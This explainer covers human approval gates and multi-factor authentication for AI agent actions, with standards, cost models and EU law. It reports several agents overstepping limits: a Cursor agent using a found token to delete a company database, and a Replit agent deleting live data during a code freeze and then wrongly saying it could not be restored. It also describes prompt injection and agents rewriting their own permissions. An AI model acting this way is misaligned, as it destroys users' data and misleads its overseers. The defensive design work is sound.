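# Multi-factor authentication and human approval for high-stakes decisions made by AI agents

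## What is an authenticated human approval?

Authenticated human approval is a safeguard for AI systems that act on their own. It requires a person to prove their identity and approve a proposed action before it takes effect. The safeguard combines two older practices in computer security: confirmation before a consequential step, and multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code or a fingerprint. Confirmation alone is already common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 AI agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask the user to approve actions while the agent works.

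Suppose an agent drafts a police report about a burglary call from the audio of the officer's camera. The officer must approve the draft before a records system files it. Prosecutors and defence lawyers may later rely on the report, and they will want to know whose account it is. They can't learn much from a click on "Approve" unless somebody can show who clicked and what that person approved.

### Agents, tool calls and approval gates

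An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text for a person to read. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots similarly. It is a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards.

A tool is a function, such as sending an email or filing a report, that the program around an AI model makes available to it, with a description of what the function does and what inputs it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request called a tool call (file report 4471, say), and the surrounding program, not the model, runs the function.

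Because the request and its execution are separate steps, a developer can put an approval gate between them. At this gate, the program holds the agent's proposed action until an approver, a person entitled to decide, allows or refuses it.

OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a page of developer documentation, describes a customer-support agent with a tool that cancels orders, which the developer has set to require approval. When the model calls the tool, the program records an interruption and returns the pending call to the developer's application, along with the saved state of the run. The application approves or rejects the call and resumes the run from where it stopped, possibly much later. OpenAI writes that "a person or policy" may decide, so approval need not involve a human. The sample code is a demonstration that approves every pending call after printing its name, and a developer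 would replace this with a real decision. The developer would also have to add any check on who is deciding, because the approval command takes the pending call as its only input.

Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) describe three common arrangements for approval gates in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a review of how developers build such agents. The program can pause before every potentially consequential action, let the agent act and show a person the result before committing it, or run unattended until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data or an irreversible step. For the police report, the natural place for the gate is just before filing, when the draft can still be discarded.

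### Proof of identity

The US standards institute NIST divides authentication factors into three kinds: something you know, such as a password; something you have, such as a phone or hardware key; and something you are, such as a fingerprint or face. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires at least two different kinds, so a password followed by a secret question doesn't qualify, because both are things you know.

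*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current rules for federal systems, requires two distinct factors at the upper two of its three assurance levels. Under these rules, a fingerprint is never an authenticator by itself and must be used with a physical device. One device can supply both factors. For example, a passkey is a cryptographic key on a person's phone or computer that signs a challenge after a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, so the person shows possession of the device and unlocks it in one step. A one-time code is sent by message or generated by an app, and works only once or for a short time. It shows only possession, so it needs a second factor such as a password.

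Counting factors can mislead, because two factors give independent protection only if obtaining one brings an attacker no closer to obtaining the other. If someone types a password and a one-time code into the same fake login page, the thief behind the page gets both. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) concludes that the two amount to one factor against this thief. An AI agent can itself become the attacker if hostile text in an email or a web page takes control of it, so a passkey or code generator that the agent can operate adds no independent protection.

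Successful authentication also proves less than people tend to assume. It gives reasonable assurance that the person logging in controls the authenticators for a given account, and so is probably the same person as last time. NIST's rules even allow the account to carry a pseudonym. Linking the account to a named officer depends on the checks the police department made when it set up the account. The rules are aimed at theft, and Temoshok and colleagues state that the assurance levels do not protect against people who willingly share their credentials.

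Step-up authentication is a fresh or stronger proof of identity for one risky action within a session that is already open. For example, the code-hosting service GitHub requires users who are already signed in to authenticate again before deleting their account or adding a new access key (GitHub, *Sudo mode*). *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) sets out an internet standard for the general case. A program sends a request with an access token, a digital pass it obtained when the user logged in. If that login is too weak or too old for the request, the service refuses and returns an error that specifies what it would accept. The user authenticates again, and the program receives a new token and repeats the request. One example in the standard is a shop that requires stronger proof for purchases above a certain value.

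### Four things that are easy to confuse

When an officer approves the burglary report at a well-built gate, four things happen within a few seconds. The officer proves who they are, which is authentication. The system checks that this officer may approve this report, which is authorization. The officer allows the agent's call to file it, which is approval. The officer also gives a sign-off, a recorded statement that they have reviewed the report and take responsibility for it. For a police report, that amounts to vouching that the account is true.

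Each of these can exist without the others. A dispatcher who logs in with a password and a phone code to check the day's roster has only authenticated. A sergeant on holiday still has the authority to approve the squad's reports, because that authority is a database entry that remains whether or not it is used. A witness who signs a written statement vouches for its content but has no account on the records system and no authority to file anything in it.

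Without authentication, an approval can come from anyone who reaches an unlocked terminal and presses the button. Something similar has happened with agents. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which researchers spent two weeks attacking agents to find their weaknesses. An agent asked for confirmation before performing a destructive reset, then double-checked. Both confirmations came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. The agent stopped and got approval, as it was supposed to, but nobody had established who gave it.

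Agents complicate authentication because the system must identify two parties and manage two sets of permissions. South separates authentication of the agent, which confirms the software's identity, from authentication of the human user, whose intention to delegate the system must also record. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), an account of a system that runs coding agents for scientists, distinguishes identity, which links an agent's actions to a user, from authorization, which determines what the agent may do alone. For example, an officer may be allowed to file reports while the officer's agent is allowed only to draft them. If the agent uses the officer's login, the system cannot enforce that difference.

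The system can test a passkey or look up a permission and get a definite answer, but it can't check a sign-off this way. A sign-off is a person's claim about a text, and that person may be mistaken or may not have read it. An officer can authenticate properly, have the authority to approve the report, and still sign off on an inaccurate account.

### Why logging in is not approving

Suppose a police officer logs in at 8 a.m. with a password and a phone, and at 9 a.m. an AI agent files a burglary report through the officer's account. The login used MFA, but it doesn't show that the officer approved the report.

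NIST's *Session Management*, the part of the same guidelines that covers what happens after login, explains how the nine o'clock request is linked to the eight o'clock login. After authentication, the service and the user's software share a secret, often in a browser cookie. The software then continues the session by presenting the secret or proving that it holds it. At nine o'clock, the service therefore has evidence that the request came from software holding the secret from the login, but no new evidence about the person. NIST also sets a rule for access tokens, which let an application act on a user's behalf. A service must not treat the presence of a token, without other signals, as a sign that the user is present, because the token may still be valid long after the user has left.

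Time limits help only a little. Temoshok and colleagues recommend ending two-factor sessions after 24 hours overall or one hour without activity. At the highest level, the limits are 12 hours overall and 15 minutes without activity. The inactivity limit is meant for people who walk away without logging out. But any activity restarts that clock, and requests an agent sends through the officer's browser would presumably count. The agent could therefore keep the session open while the officer is at lunch, until the overall limit ended it.

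The logs may not show afterwards who acted, either. South reports that an agent's call on a user's behalf is often indistinguishable in the logs from the user's own act. In the burglary case, the log would show a report filed from the officer's account at nine, whether the officer pressed the button, the agent filed the report unasked, or a colleague filed it from the officer's desk.

NIST advises against making people authenticate constantly, since tedious prompts push them into workarounds. It makes more sense to ask again at the moments that matter, as step-up authentication does. But even a fresh login falls short of an approval. Once a GitHub user has re-authenticated, they can perform further sensitive actions for two hours without another prompt, and each such action restarts the two hours. An agent working in the same browser would not be prompted during that time either. The standard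 from Bertocci and Campbell allows a much stricter limit, and in one example the login must be no more than five seconds old. The recorded login time also stays the same when a program renews its token, so an old login can't pass for a new one. The new token conveys when and how the user authenticated, but it does not establish that the user looked at report 4471 and agreed to its filing.

MFA for an approval therefore has to do more than MFA at login. Kodathala and colleagues propose a two-part test. Someone who has taken over the agent must be unable to give the approval, and the approval must be valid only for the exact action the system then carries out. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat window fails the first part. A one-time code on its own fails the second, because the code is the same whatever the agent does next. The technical link between an approval and one exact action is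 called its binding. A passkey signature can provide this link if the system builds the challenge from the action itself.

### From draft to record

The burglary report passes through seven stages. According to Kodathala and colleagues, attacks on approvals target what the person sees, what the person's device signs or what the system executes afterwards. These correspond to the show, prove-identity and file stages below. Problems at the other four stages often arise without an attacker.

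1. Draft. The agent writes the report from the camera audio. It may mishear a name, attribute a remark to the wrong person or include something that never happened.

2. Hold. The agent calls the filing tool, and the program holds the call. The gate may be missing, or the agent may be able to remove it. CyberScoop, a trade publication, reports that guidance from cybersecurity agencies gives system designers, and never the agent, the job of deciding which actions need approval. *PegasusAI Studio* requires a prompt for any write outside the user's project folders partly because an agent might otherwise rewrite its own permissions.

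3. Show. An approval card, the screen that presents the request, tells the officer what they are about to allow. If the agent composes the card, the officer may be reading a summary that leaves out the sentence that matters.

4. Decide. The officer reads the draft, corrects it, and allows or refuses the filing. The officer may approve without reading, out of automation bias (a tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough) or approval fatigue, the decline in attention as requests pile up. Wang and colleagues note that a single programming task can set off dozens of prompts, and that users turn into "OK-button machines".

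5. Prove identity. The officer authenticates for this approval, perhaps with a fingerprint on a phone, in which case deciding and proving identity may be one gesture. A colleague who has the officer's phone and PIN can do the same.

6. File. The program releases the held call, and the records system stores the report. The text may have changed since the officer saw it, so that the department files a version nobody approved.

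7. Record. The system keeps an audit trail of who generated, changed, approved and submitted the report, and when. The trail may show only the officer's account, or there may be no trail: in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how software developers work with coding agents, only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

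## Why require a person's approval, and for which actions?

Four claims support requiring a person's approval before an agent acts. Agents make mistakes, and text they read can mislead them. Some of their actions can't be undone. Someone must be accountable for the result. An agent that works with its user's credentials looks like the user to other systems, so a click on "Approve" is, by itself, weak evidence that the user approved.

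These claims support different parts of the safeguard. Error and irreversibility are reasons to stop an action before it happens. Accountability is a reason to have a person decide, because a second program can block a bad action but can't be held accountable for one. Shared credentials are a reason to make that person authenticate. These claims don't show that every action needs approval, and the objections to each help determine which actions do.

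### Mistakes and misleading text

Some of an agent's mistakes come from taking a goal too literally. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an agent whose job is to maximise a system's uptime. The agent might turn off security updates because they require reboots.

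Attackers cause other mistakes. For example, an attacker might send an email-monitoring agent a message with instructions to download malware. This attack, known as prompt injection, is possible because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as the same kind of text. An agent that drafts police reports would also be exposed to it if it read emails from witnesses.

An agent under an attacker's control can't be relied on to stop itself, so the check has to come from outside it. A second AI model can do some of the checking. The agencies suggest approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and a person's approval as well for actions with high stakes. Adding a person makes sense because the text that manipulated the first model may also manipulate the second.

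### Two deleted databases

According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command also removed the backups stored with the database and the outage lasted 30 hours.

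PocketOS kept its data with Railway, a hosting company. Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained the deletion in a blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and treated deletion as a step towards fixing it. On the user's computer, it found a long-lived token that gave access to everything in the customer's account, and it used the token to send Railway's servers a deletion command. The servers handled the command as they would one from the customer's own scripts and deleted the data at once. A person who deleted the same data through Railway's web dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

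In the other case, from July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an application with an agent from the programming platform Replit. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to do nothing further without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that the data couldn't be restored.

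Both owners got their data back. Railway recovered the PocketOS database from separate copies it keeps in case of disaster, and Lemkin recovered his with Replit's restore function. But neither owner knew at the time that the data could be recovered, and PocketOS's customers went more than a day without service.

Neither case had an effective gate. Lemkin had only told the agent in conversation to ask first, and Replit's software could carry out the deletion whether or not the model obeyed. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026), a method for specifying what business agents may do, therefore puts limits on an agent's authority outside the model, where the model can't override them. The safest place for a gate is in the system that carries out the action. In the PocketOS case, a gate on a "delete database" button in the coding tool would not have stopped the deletion, because the agent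 sent its command to Railway by another route.

### Could tighter permissions do the job?

An engineer might argue that PocketOS needed a weaker token rather than human approval. Railway also responded with a technical fix, extending the 48-hour delay to deletions by command. It already offered single-project tokens and a connection for AI tools that uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on the user's disk. None of these measures requires a person to approve a deletion.

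*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the approach further by proposing an operating system for agents. Before an agent starts, it must submit a manifest listing the data, websites, tools and output channels that the task needs. The system then builds an environment that contains only those. If the manifest doesn't mention network access, the environment has no functions for reaching a network, so an attacker who takes over the agent has none to call. Unlike most human approvers, a limit like this works as well on the thousandth request as on the first.

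A permission that allows good uses of a power also allows bad ones. An agent permitted to file burglary reports, for example, can file a false one. Zhao and colleagues recognise a related problem, that an agent allowed to read internal data, summarise it and write a report can leak secrets using only the functions it is permitted to use. Their manifest therefore requires a person to confirm actions such as sending emails, deploying software and transferring money.

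An undo period helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and it does nothing about an email that the recipient has already read. Similarly, correcting a burglary report doesn't undo an arrest that officers made based on the first version. It makes sense to first remove the permissions an agent doesn't need, then make the remaining actions reversible where possible, and require a person's approval for the actions that can't be reversed.

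Better permissions also fix part of the credentials problem. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to give each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. Railway could then have distinguished the PocketOS agent from its user, which might seem to remove the need for the approver to authenticate.

A separate identity for an agent shows who made a request, but not who approved it. An agent that operates its user's browser can press "Approve" in the user's session. An agent with a genuine identity can also act improperly. The agencies describe a procurement agent with broad access to an organisation's finances and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent relies on, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the agent's identity is real.

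### Who takes the blame

If an agent files a false burglary report, a court can't cross-examine the agent and the department can't discipline it. The cause of an error may also be hard to find. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, payments are approved by several agents, one that plans, one that retrieves data and one that executes, and their separate logs don't show which of them introduced an error. The agencies want organisations to decide in advance who is responsible, and the obvious way to do that is to require an identified person to approve the action.

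The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made the best-known argument against this solution in the 2019 article *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system plays a similar role, taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent while the technology's reputation survives. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on the automation that had left them unpractised and then handed them control when the sensors failed.

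An approval gate can easily produce the same result. An officer might have thirty AI-drafted reports to approve before the end of a shift, no time to replay the camera audio, and a supervisor who complains about delays. Multi-factor authentication makes this officer's position worse because it provides strong evidence of who to blame for a mistake without helping the officer find it.

Elish's objection is right about gates like this one. It has less force where the approver has real control, which means enough time, access to the underlying evidence, the skill to judge it, and freedom to refuse without a penalty. Removing the approver wouldn't solve the problem, because the vendor, the department and whoever configured the agent would then share responsibility, and each could blame the others. A good audit trail can protect the approver. If it shows that the department allotted ninety seconds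 per report, it is evidence about the department's choices as well as the officer's. This helps only if investigators look beyond the name on the approval, and a department that wants to blame the officer has little reason to encourage that.

### When a gate is worth its cost

Approval gates are slow, and most of what a competent agent proposes is fine. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the resulting dilemma, in which too many prompts cause approval fatigue and too few allow irreversible damage.

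A short calculation shows where the balance lies. A gate pays for itself when

p·d·L > c + (1−p)·r·B

In this inequality, p is the chance that a proposed action is wrong, d is the share of wrong actions the approver refuses, and L is the loss from a wrong action that goes ahead. The left side is the average loss the gate prevents per action. On the right, c is the cost of the review, r is the share of correct actions the approver refuses by mistake, and B is the loss from each mistaken refusal.

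Suppose that 2% of an agent's proposed actions are wrong, the approver refuses half of those, and each wrong action the approver allows costs $5,000. Requiring approval then prevents 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $50 of loss per proposed action. If each review costs $4 and the approver wrongly refuses 5% of correct actions at $20 each, requiring approval costs $4 + 0.98 × 0.05 × $20 = $4.98 per proposed action, about a tenth of the loss it prevents. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time. All the figures are illustrative, not measurements.

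| Case | Loss prevented per action | Cost of the gate per action | Does it pay? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting case (L = $5,000, d = 0.5) | $50.00 | $4.98 | Yes |
| Low stakes (L = $20, d = 0.5) | $0.20 | $4.98 | No |
| Poor checking (L = $5,000, d = 0.04) | $4.00 | $4.98 | No |

In the low-stakes case, spending $5 to guard against an average loss of 40 cents isn't worthwhile. The poor-checking result matters more because the stakes are as high as in the starting case and the officer approves every report with a fingerprint, yet the department would save money by removing the gate. With these numbers, an approver has to refuse about 5% of wrong actions for the gate to break even.

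A careless approver is quicker, so c would fall along with d. But even if the review were free, the gate would prevent only $4 of loss per action instead of $50. Stronger authentication can't make up the difference. It protects against someone other than the approver giving the approval, but it doesn't change how many honest mistakes the approver notices.

If agents improve until fewer than about 0.2% of their proposed actions are wrong, and the other numbers from the starting case stay the same, then by the formula the gate is no longer worthwhile. An undo period also makes the gate less worthwhile, because it reduces L. For PocketOS, a 48-hour delay could have reduced the loss of a business's records to a few minutes of annoyance.

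The calculation has several limits. It uses averages, so it treats fifty losses of $100 the same as one loss of $5,000, which a small company may not survive. It assumes p is fixed, but an attacker who finds a weakness will exploit it repeatedly. It also assumes that approvers are as likely to catch expensive mistakes as cheap ones. Finally, it leaves out accountability. A police department may want an officer to answer for every report, even in a category where review costs more than it saves.

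### Sorting actions into tiers

Few organisations could estimate all six numbers for every action, so designers use rougher categories. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends three. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead without human involvement, medium-risk actions go ahead but the system notifies an operator, and high-risk or irreversible actions wait for explicit approval. The joint guidance sorts actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. These correspond closely to the formula, because likelihood is p, and impact and reversibility together determine L.

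For the agent that drafts burglary reports, the tiers might look like this:

- looking up the time of the emergency call, or saving a draft, needs no approval
- asking the dispatch centre for a recording of the call goes ahead, and the officer gets a notice
- filing the report, or emailing it to a prosecutor, waits for the officer's approval

Deleting the camera footage belongs in none of these. No routine task of this agent requires it, so the system should refuse the request without asking anyone. In Huang and Zhou's design, the program first applies rules that forbid actions, then rules that allow them automatically, and sends whatever remains to a person, including actions the designers never thought of.

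The middle tier calls for some caution, because a notice is useful only if someone reads it while the action can still be reversed. If no one reads it and the action can't be reversed, the action runs without oversight.

An action's tier has to depend on its target and inputs as well as the tool it uses, because the same email function can send a reminder to the officer or a suspect's address to a newspaper. Abdelwahab notes that Railway's servers treated a live system and a test copy alike, although deleting the two has very different consequences. Huang and Zhou warn that very fine categories become a burden to maintain, although coarse ones block safe actions.

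### Standing permissions and small actions that add up

Designers can reduce the number of prompts with standing permissions, which cover a class of similar actions in advance. An officer might let the agent look up dispatch records for the officer's own cases, up to fifty times, until Friday. One review then covers up to fifty lookups, which lowers c for each of them. The officer can authenticate once, when granting the permission.

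Limits on a standing permission, such as which actions it covers and how long it lasts, provide the protection here. The token in the PocketOS case was in effect a long-lived standing permission to do anything in the account, though its owner probably never thought of it as an approval.

Even if a permission lasts all week, the system should check it against each new request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about systems that check permissions only at start-up and then rely on the stored answer. In one of their scenarios, an agent that handles customer support tickets keeps using old authorisation decisions after an attacker has compromised one of its components. The attacker then reaches account functions that should have required a fresh check for every request. Permissions are easier to withdraw if they have expiry dates and there is a record of who granted each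 one.

Limits on single actions also fail to limit their total. If an agent may make payments below $50 without asking, it can make 200 payments of $49 and spend $9,800. A bug that repeats a payment would have the same effect. Huang and Zhou recommend spending caps and limits on the rate of requests to contain actions that are "individually safe but collectively dangerous". A cap should cover the total for the user or account, because an agent that can start other agents could otherwise divide the payments among them.

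Repeated errors also change the result of the threshold calculation. Reviewing one action with $20 at stake isn't worth $5. But if an agent repeats the same mistake across a batch of 250 such actions, the loss is $5,000, as in the starting case, so one careful review of the batch can be worth its cost even though reviewing each action separately isn't.

Harm can also come from a combination of different actions, where there is no total to cap. Reading a confidential file may be harmless, and so may sending an email, but an agent that does one after the other can leak the file. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues propose labels that follow information through the system. The file's contents carry a "confidential" label once the agent reads them. When the agent tries to send out anything with that label, the system blocks it, removes the sensitive part or asks a person to confirm. The person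 can then review the sequence, even though neither step alone would have prompted a request.

### When nobody answers

An approver may be asleep, on holiday or dealing with an emergency, so an agent that waits for approval without a time limit can stall indefinitely. AWS lists the missing time limit as a common mistake. It recommends passing the request to a second reviewer after a set time, or falling back on a safe default.

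For most gated actions, the safe default when nobody responds is to do nothing. If silence counted as approval, an attacker could get an action approved by sending the request while the approver was asleep. Song similarly distinguishes between an agent's failure to look up evidence and an answer of "no". In Song's example, an agent screens users' product reviews before publication, and the system holds each product review as "pending review" when the service that supplies its policies is unavailable. An unanswered approval request could stay pending in the same way.

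Waiting for approval can also cause harm. If an agent detects an intruder on a network and asks to disconnect a server, every minute of delay helps the intruder. Designers might let the agent take a reversible emergency step in such cases and require approval for anything more drastic. They have to make this choice in advance for each kind of action, because the agent shouldn't decide what counts as an emergency.

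The second reviewer needs authority over the matter and their own means of authentication. If a station's night sergeant uses the day sergeant's PIN, the station avoids the delay but can no longer prove who gave the approval.

### What governments ask for

The most detailed legal rule on human oversight is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission's *Article 14*). Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action. Its requirements resemble the conditions that would answer Elish's objection, but they omit time and freedom from pressure, which depend on the employer.

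Article 14 does contain one true approval gate, for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in camera footage against a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it can be absent where a false match could do the most harm. Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the two people may come from the same organisation and one may be the system's operator. It adds that automatically recording both verifications in the system's logs could be sufficient, and it doesn't call for multi-factor authentication.

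Article 14 does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to a timeline that the parliament's research service updated in October (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025)), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

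It is also unclear how regulators will test compliance. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of the standards meant to support the high-risk rules, and it covers quality management, not oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers methods that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but estimating d requires an experiment.

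Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases authorised by law. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Unlike an approval gate, this intervention can come after the decision. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police work on criminal cases.

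Adding an approver doesn't automatically take a decision outside Article 22. In 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities require meaningful, not token, involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023, holding in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that an automated credit score can itself be the decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Approval by a bank employee who simply follows the score may therefore make no legal difference.

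The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026) that the change would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions, and could reduce human intervention to a formality. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change.

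Official guidance on agents is more specific about approval, but it isn't binding. The joint guidance announced by CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, on 1 May 2026 calls for human approval before high-impact actions such as system resets, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records. Under this guidance, any request to delete logs should wait for a person's review, and agents should by default stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. In a notice that July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again recommended both human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions and giving agents only the permissions they need.

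The joint guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and it doesn't treat human approval as a reason to give them dangerous work. This is in tension with its advice on approving high-impact actions. One way to reconcile the two is to treat approval as protection for when an agent goes beyond its assigned task. The agencies also want agents to present fresh cryptographic proof of identity before every privileged call, but their recommendations on human approval don't require the same of the approver.

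## How does the request reach the person and return to the agent?

Suppose a police officer uploads the camera audio from a burglary call and goes back on patrol. Twenty minutes later, an AI agent has drafted the report and needs approval to file it, but nobody is at the computer to click "Approve". The request has to reach the officer's phone, and the officer's answer has to come back in a form that the records system will accept.

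Most standards for sending a request to a person and returning the answer to the agent build on OAuth, which lets a program use an account in limited ways without knowing the user's password. In the burglary case, the agent's program is the software that runs the model and sends its tool calls. A login service authenticates the department's staff and issues access tokens. The records system stores reports and should file one only if the tool call includes a suitable token.

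### Asking through the officer's phone

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a protocol for getting a person's decision on a separate device. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, give examples such as a bank teller authenticating a customer and a shopper approving a payment by phone. "Backchannel" means that the program contacts the login service directly, without going through the user's browser. For the burglary report, the steps would be:

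1. The agent's program authenticates itself to the login service and asks for the officer's approval. It must identify exactly one user, for example by email address or account number. It can ask for a particular kind of authentication, but the login service makes the final choice.

2. The login service replies immediately with a random identifier for the request and the number of seconds until it expires, which is 120 in the specification's example.

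3. The login service contacts the officer, typically through a notice on their phone.

4. The officer authenticates on the phone, then allows or refuses the request.

5. If the officer allows it, the login service issues an access token, which the agent's program sends to the records system with the filing call. If the officer refuses, the program gets an error and no token.

The officer's PIN or fingerprint never passes through the agent's program.

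The program can get the outcome by poll, ping or push, and its developer chooses the mode when registering it with the login service. In poll mode, the program repeatedly checks whether the officer has decided, waiting at least five seconds between checks by default. In ping mode, the login service sends the program a message containing the identifier once there is a result, and the program then collects the token. In push mode, the login service sends the token directly to the program.

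Push mode saves a step but needs more care. The login service sends the token to an address on file, whereas in the other modes the program has to authenticate to collect it. If the address is wrong, someone else gets the token. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* includes a separate CIBA profile for financial data and other higher-risk situations.

CIBA also has an optional "binding message", a short text such as "W4SCT" that appears both on the screen where the request began and on the phone. The user compares the two to check that they are approving the right request. Despite its name, the message is only a visual cue and doesn't tie the approval to an exact action. It is also little help to an officer on patrol, who has no second screen to compare. The notice on the phone therefore has to describe the action.

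### Describing the action

An ordinary OAuth request asks for a "scope", a broad permission such as "file reports". A token with that scope could let the agent file any report. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, define a way to describe the action in structured fields instead. Their main example is a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant. A program can include these fields in a CIBA request, and a request to file one police report might contain:

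```json
[
  {
    "type": "police_report_filing",
    "locations": ["https://records.example.org/reports"],
    "actions": ["file"],
    "identifier": "report-4471",
    "draft_version": 7,
    "incident_type": "burglary"
  }
]
```

Only "type" is required in every request, and it determines which other fields may appear. The standard supplies "locations", "actions" and "identifier" for general use. The department would have to define the type and the last two fields itself. The login service must reject a request that has an unknown type, an unknown field, an invalid value or a missing required field.

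A request that lists two actions and two kinds of data in these fields covers all four combinations, so a program that needs only some of them has to send separate objects. For police reports, one object per report is easier for an officer to understand.

The login service can turn the fields into a plain question, such as "File burglary report 4471, draft 7?", without using a summary written by the agent. But the agent's program still supplies the values, and could label a different kind of incident as a burglary. The login service should therefore check them against report 4471 in the records system before showing the notice. It should also leave victims' names out of a notice that may appear on a locked phone.

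After the officer approves, the login service makes the approved details available to the records system, either inside the token or on request. The records system then has to compare them with the filing call. It should refuse the call if the details don't match, for example if the call is for report 4472 or for draft 8.

A draft number identifies the text only if nobody can change the text without changing the number, so a digest computed from the text is safer. The token can also remain valid after the filing. The standard's sample token for a single payment is valid for an hour, and none of the fields above limits a token to one use, so the records system itself has to reject a second filing.

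Auth0, a company that sells login services, combines CIBA with these structured fields for agents that work in the background. Its documentation gives "Approve payment of $50.00 to ExampleCorp" as an example of what the user might see. The fields are optional. Auth0 can also email the request as a link that opens in a browser, but it recommends phone notifications because email is more vulnerable to phishing. Email is also weaker if the agent can read the user's inbox and operate the browser, because the approval then happens on a device the agent can access.

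### When the service demands a better login

The agent's program may get no advance notice that filing requires a new login. Under the step-up standard from Bertocci and Campbell, the records system can accept the program's everyday token for saving drafts but refuse it for filing, with the error `insufficient_user_authentication`. The refusal can include `acr_values`, a list of acceptable kinds of authentication, and `max_age`, the maximum number of seconds since the user last responded to a login prompt. The program passes these requirements to the login service when it requests a new token.

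If the login service can't meet the requirements, it should return an error. Otherwise it might keep issuing tokens that the records system rejects. The program should keep its everyday token for routine calls, since using the stricter, short-lived one for everything would mean prompting the person frequently.

The standard sends the user to the login service through a browser, which doesn't suit an officer on patrol. A developer could put the requirements into a CIBA request instead. Fernandez and colleagues mention step-up authentication as a use for CIBA. However, CIBA defines a field for the kind of authentication but none for `max_age`.

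A larger limitation is that a step-up challenge doesn't specify what the user must agree to, so the new token might work for any report. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes an error, `insufficient_authorization_details`, for services that need approval of a particular action. The service would return the structured fields that the program must get approved. The records system could then describe the action itself, which is safer than relying on the agent's description. The proposal is an individual draft and not yet a standard.

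Both kinds of challenge let a service make prompts appear on a user's screen. Bertocci and Campbell warn that a malicious service could abuse this, so the login service shouldn't assume that every challenge is legitimate.

### Asking in the agent's own window

When the officer is at the computer, the agent can ask directly. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to tools, supports this with a feature called elicitation. The server that provides a tool sends a question, and the agent's application shows it to the user. The Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) describes a form mode, in which the application displays a short form and returns "accept" if the user submits it, "decline" if they refuse, or "cancel" if they close it without choosing.

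A form like this is quick, and the user can see the conversation that led to it. It works well for filling in a missing detail, such as which of two addresses the caller gave, or for confirming a step that is easy to undo.

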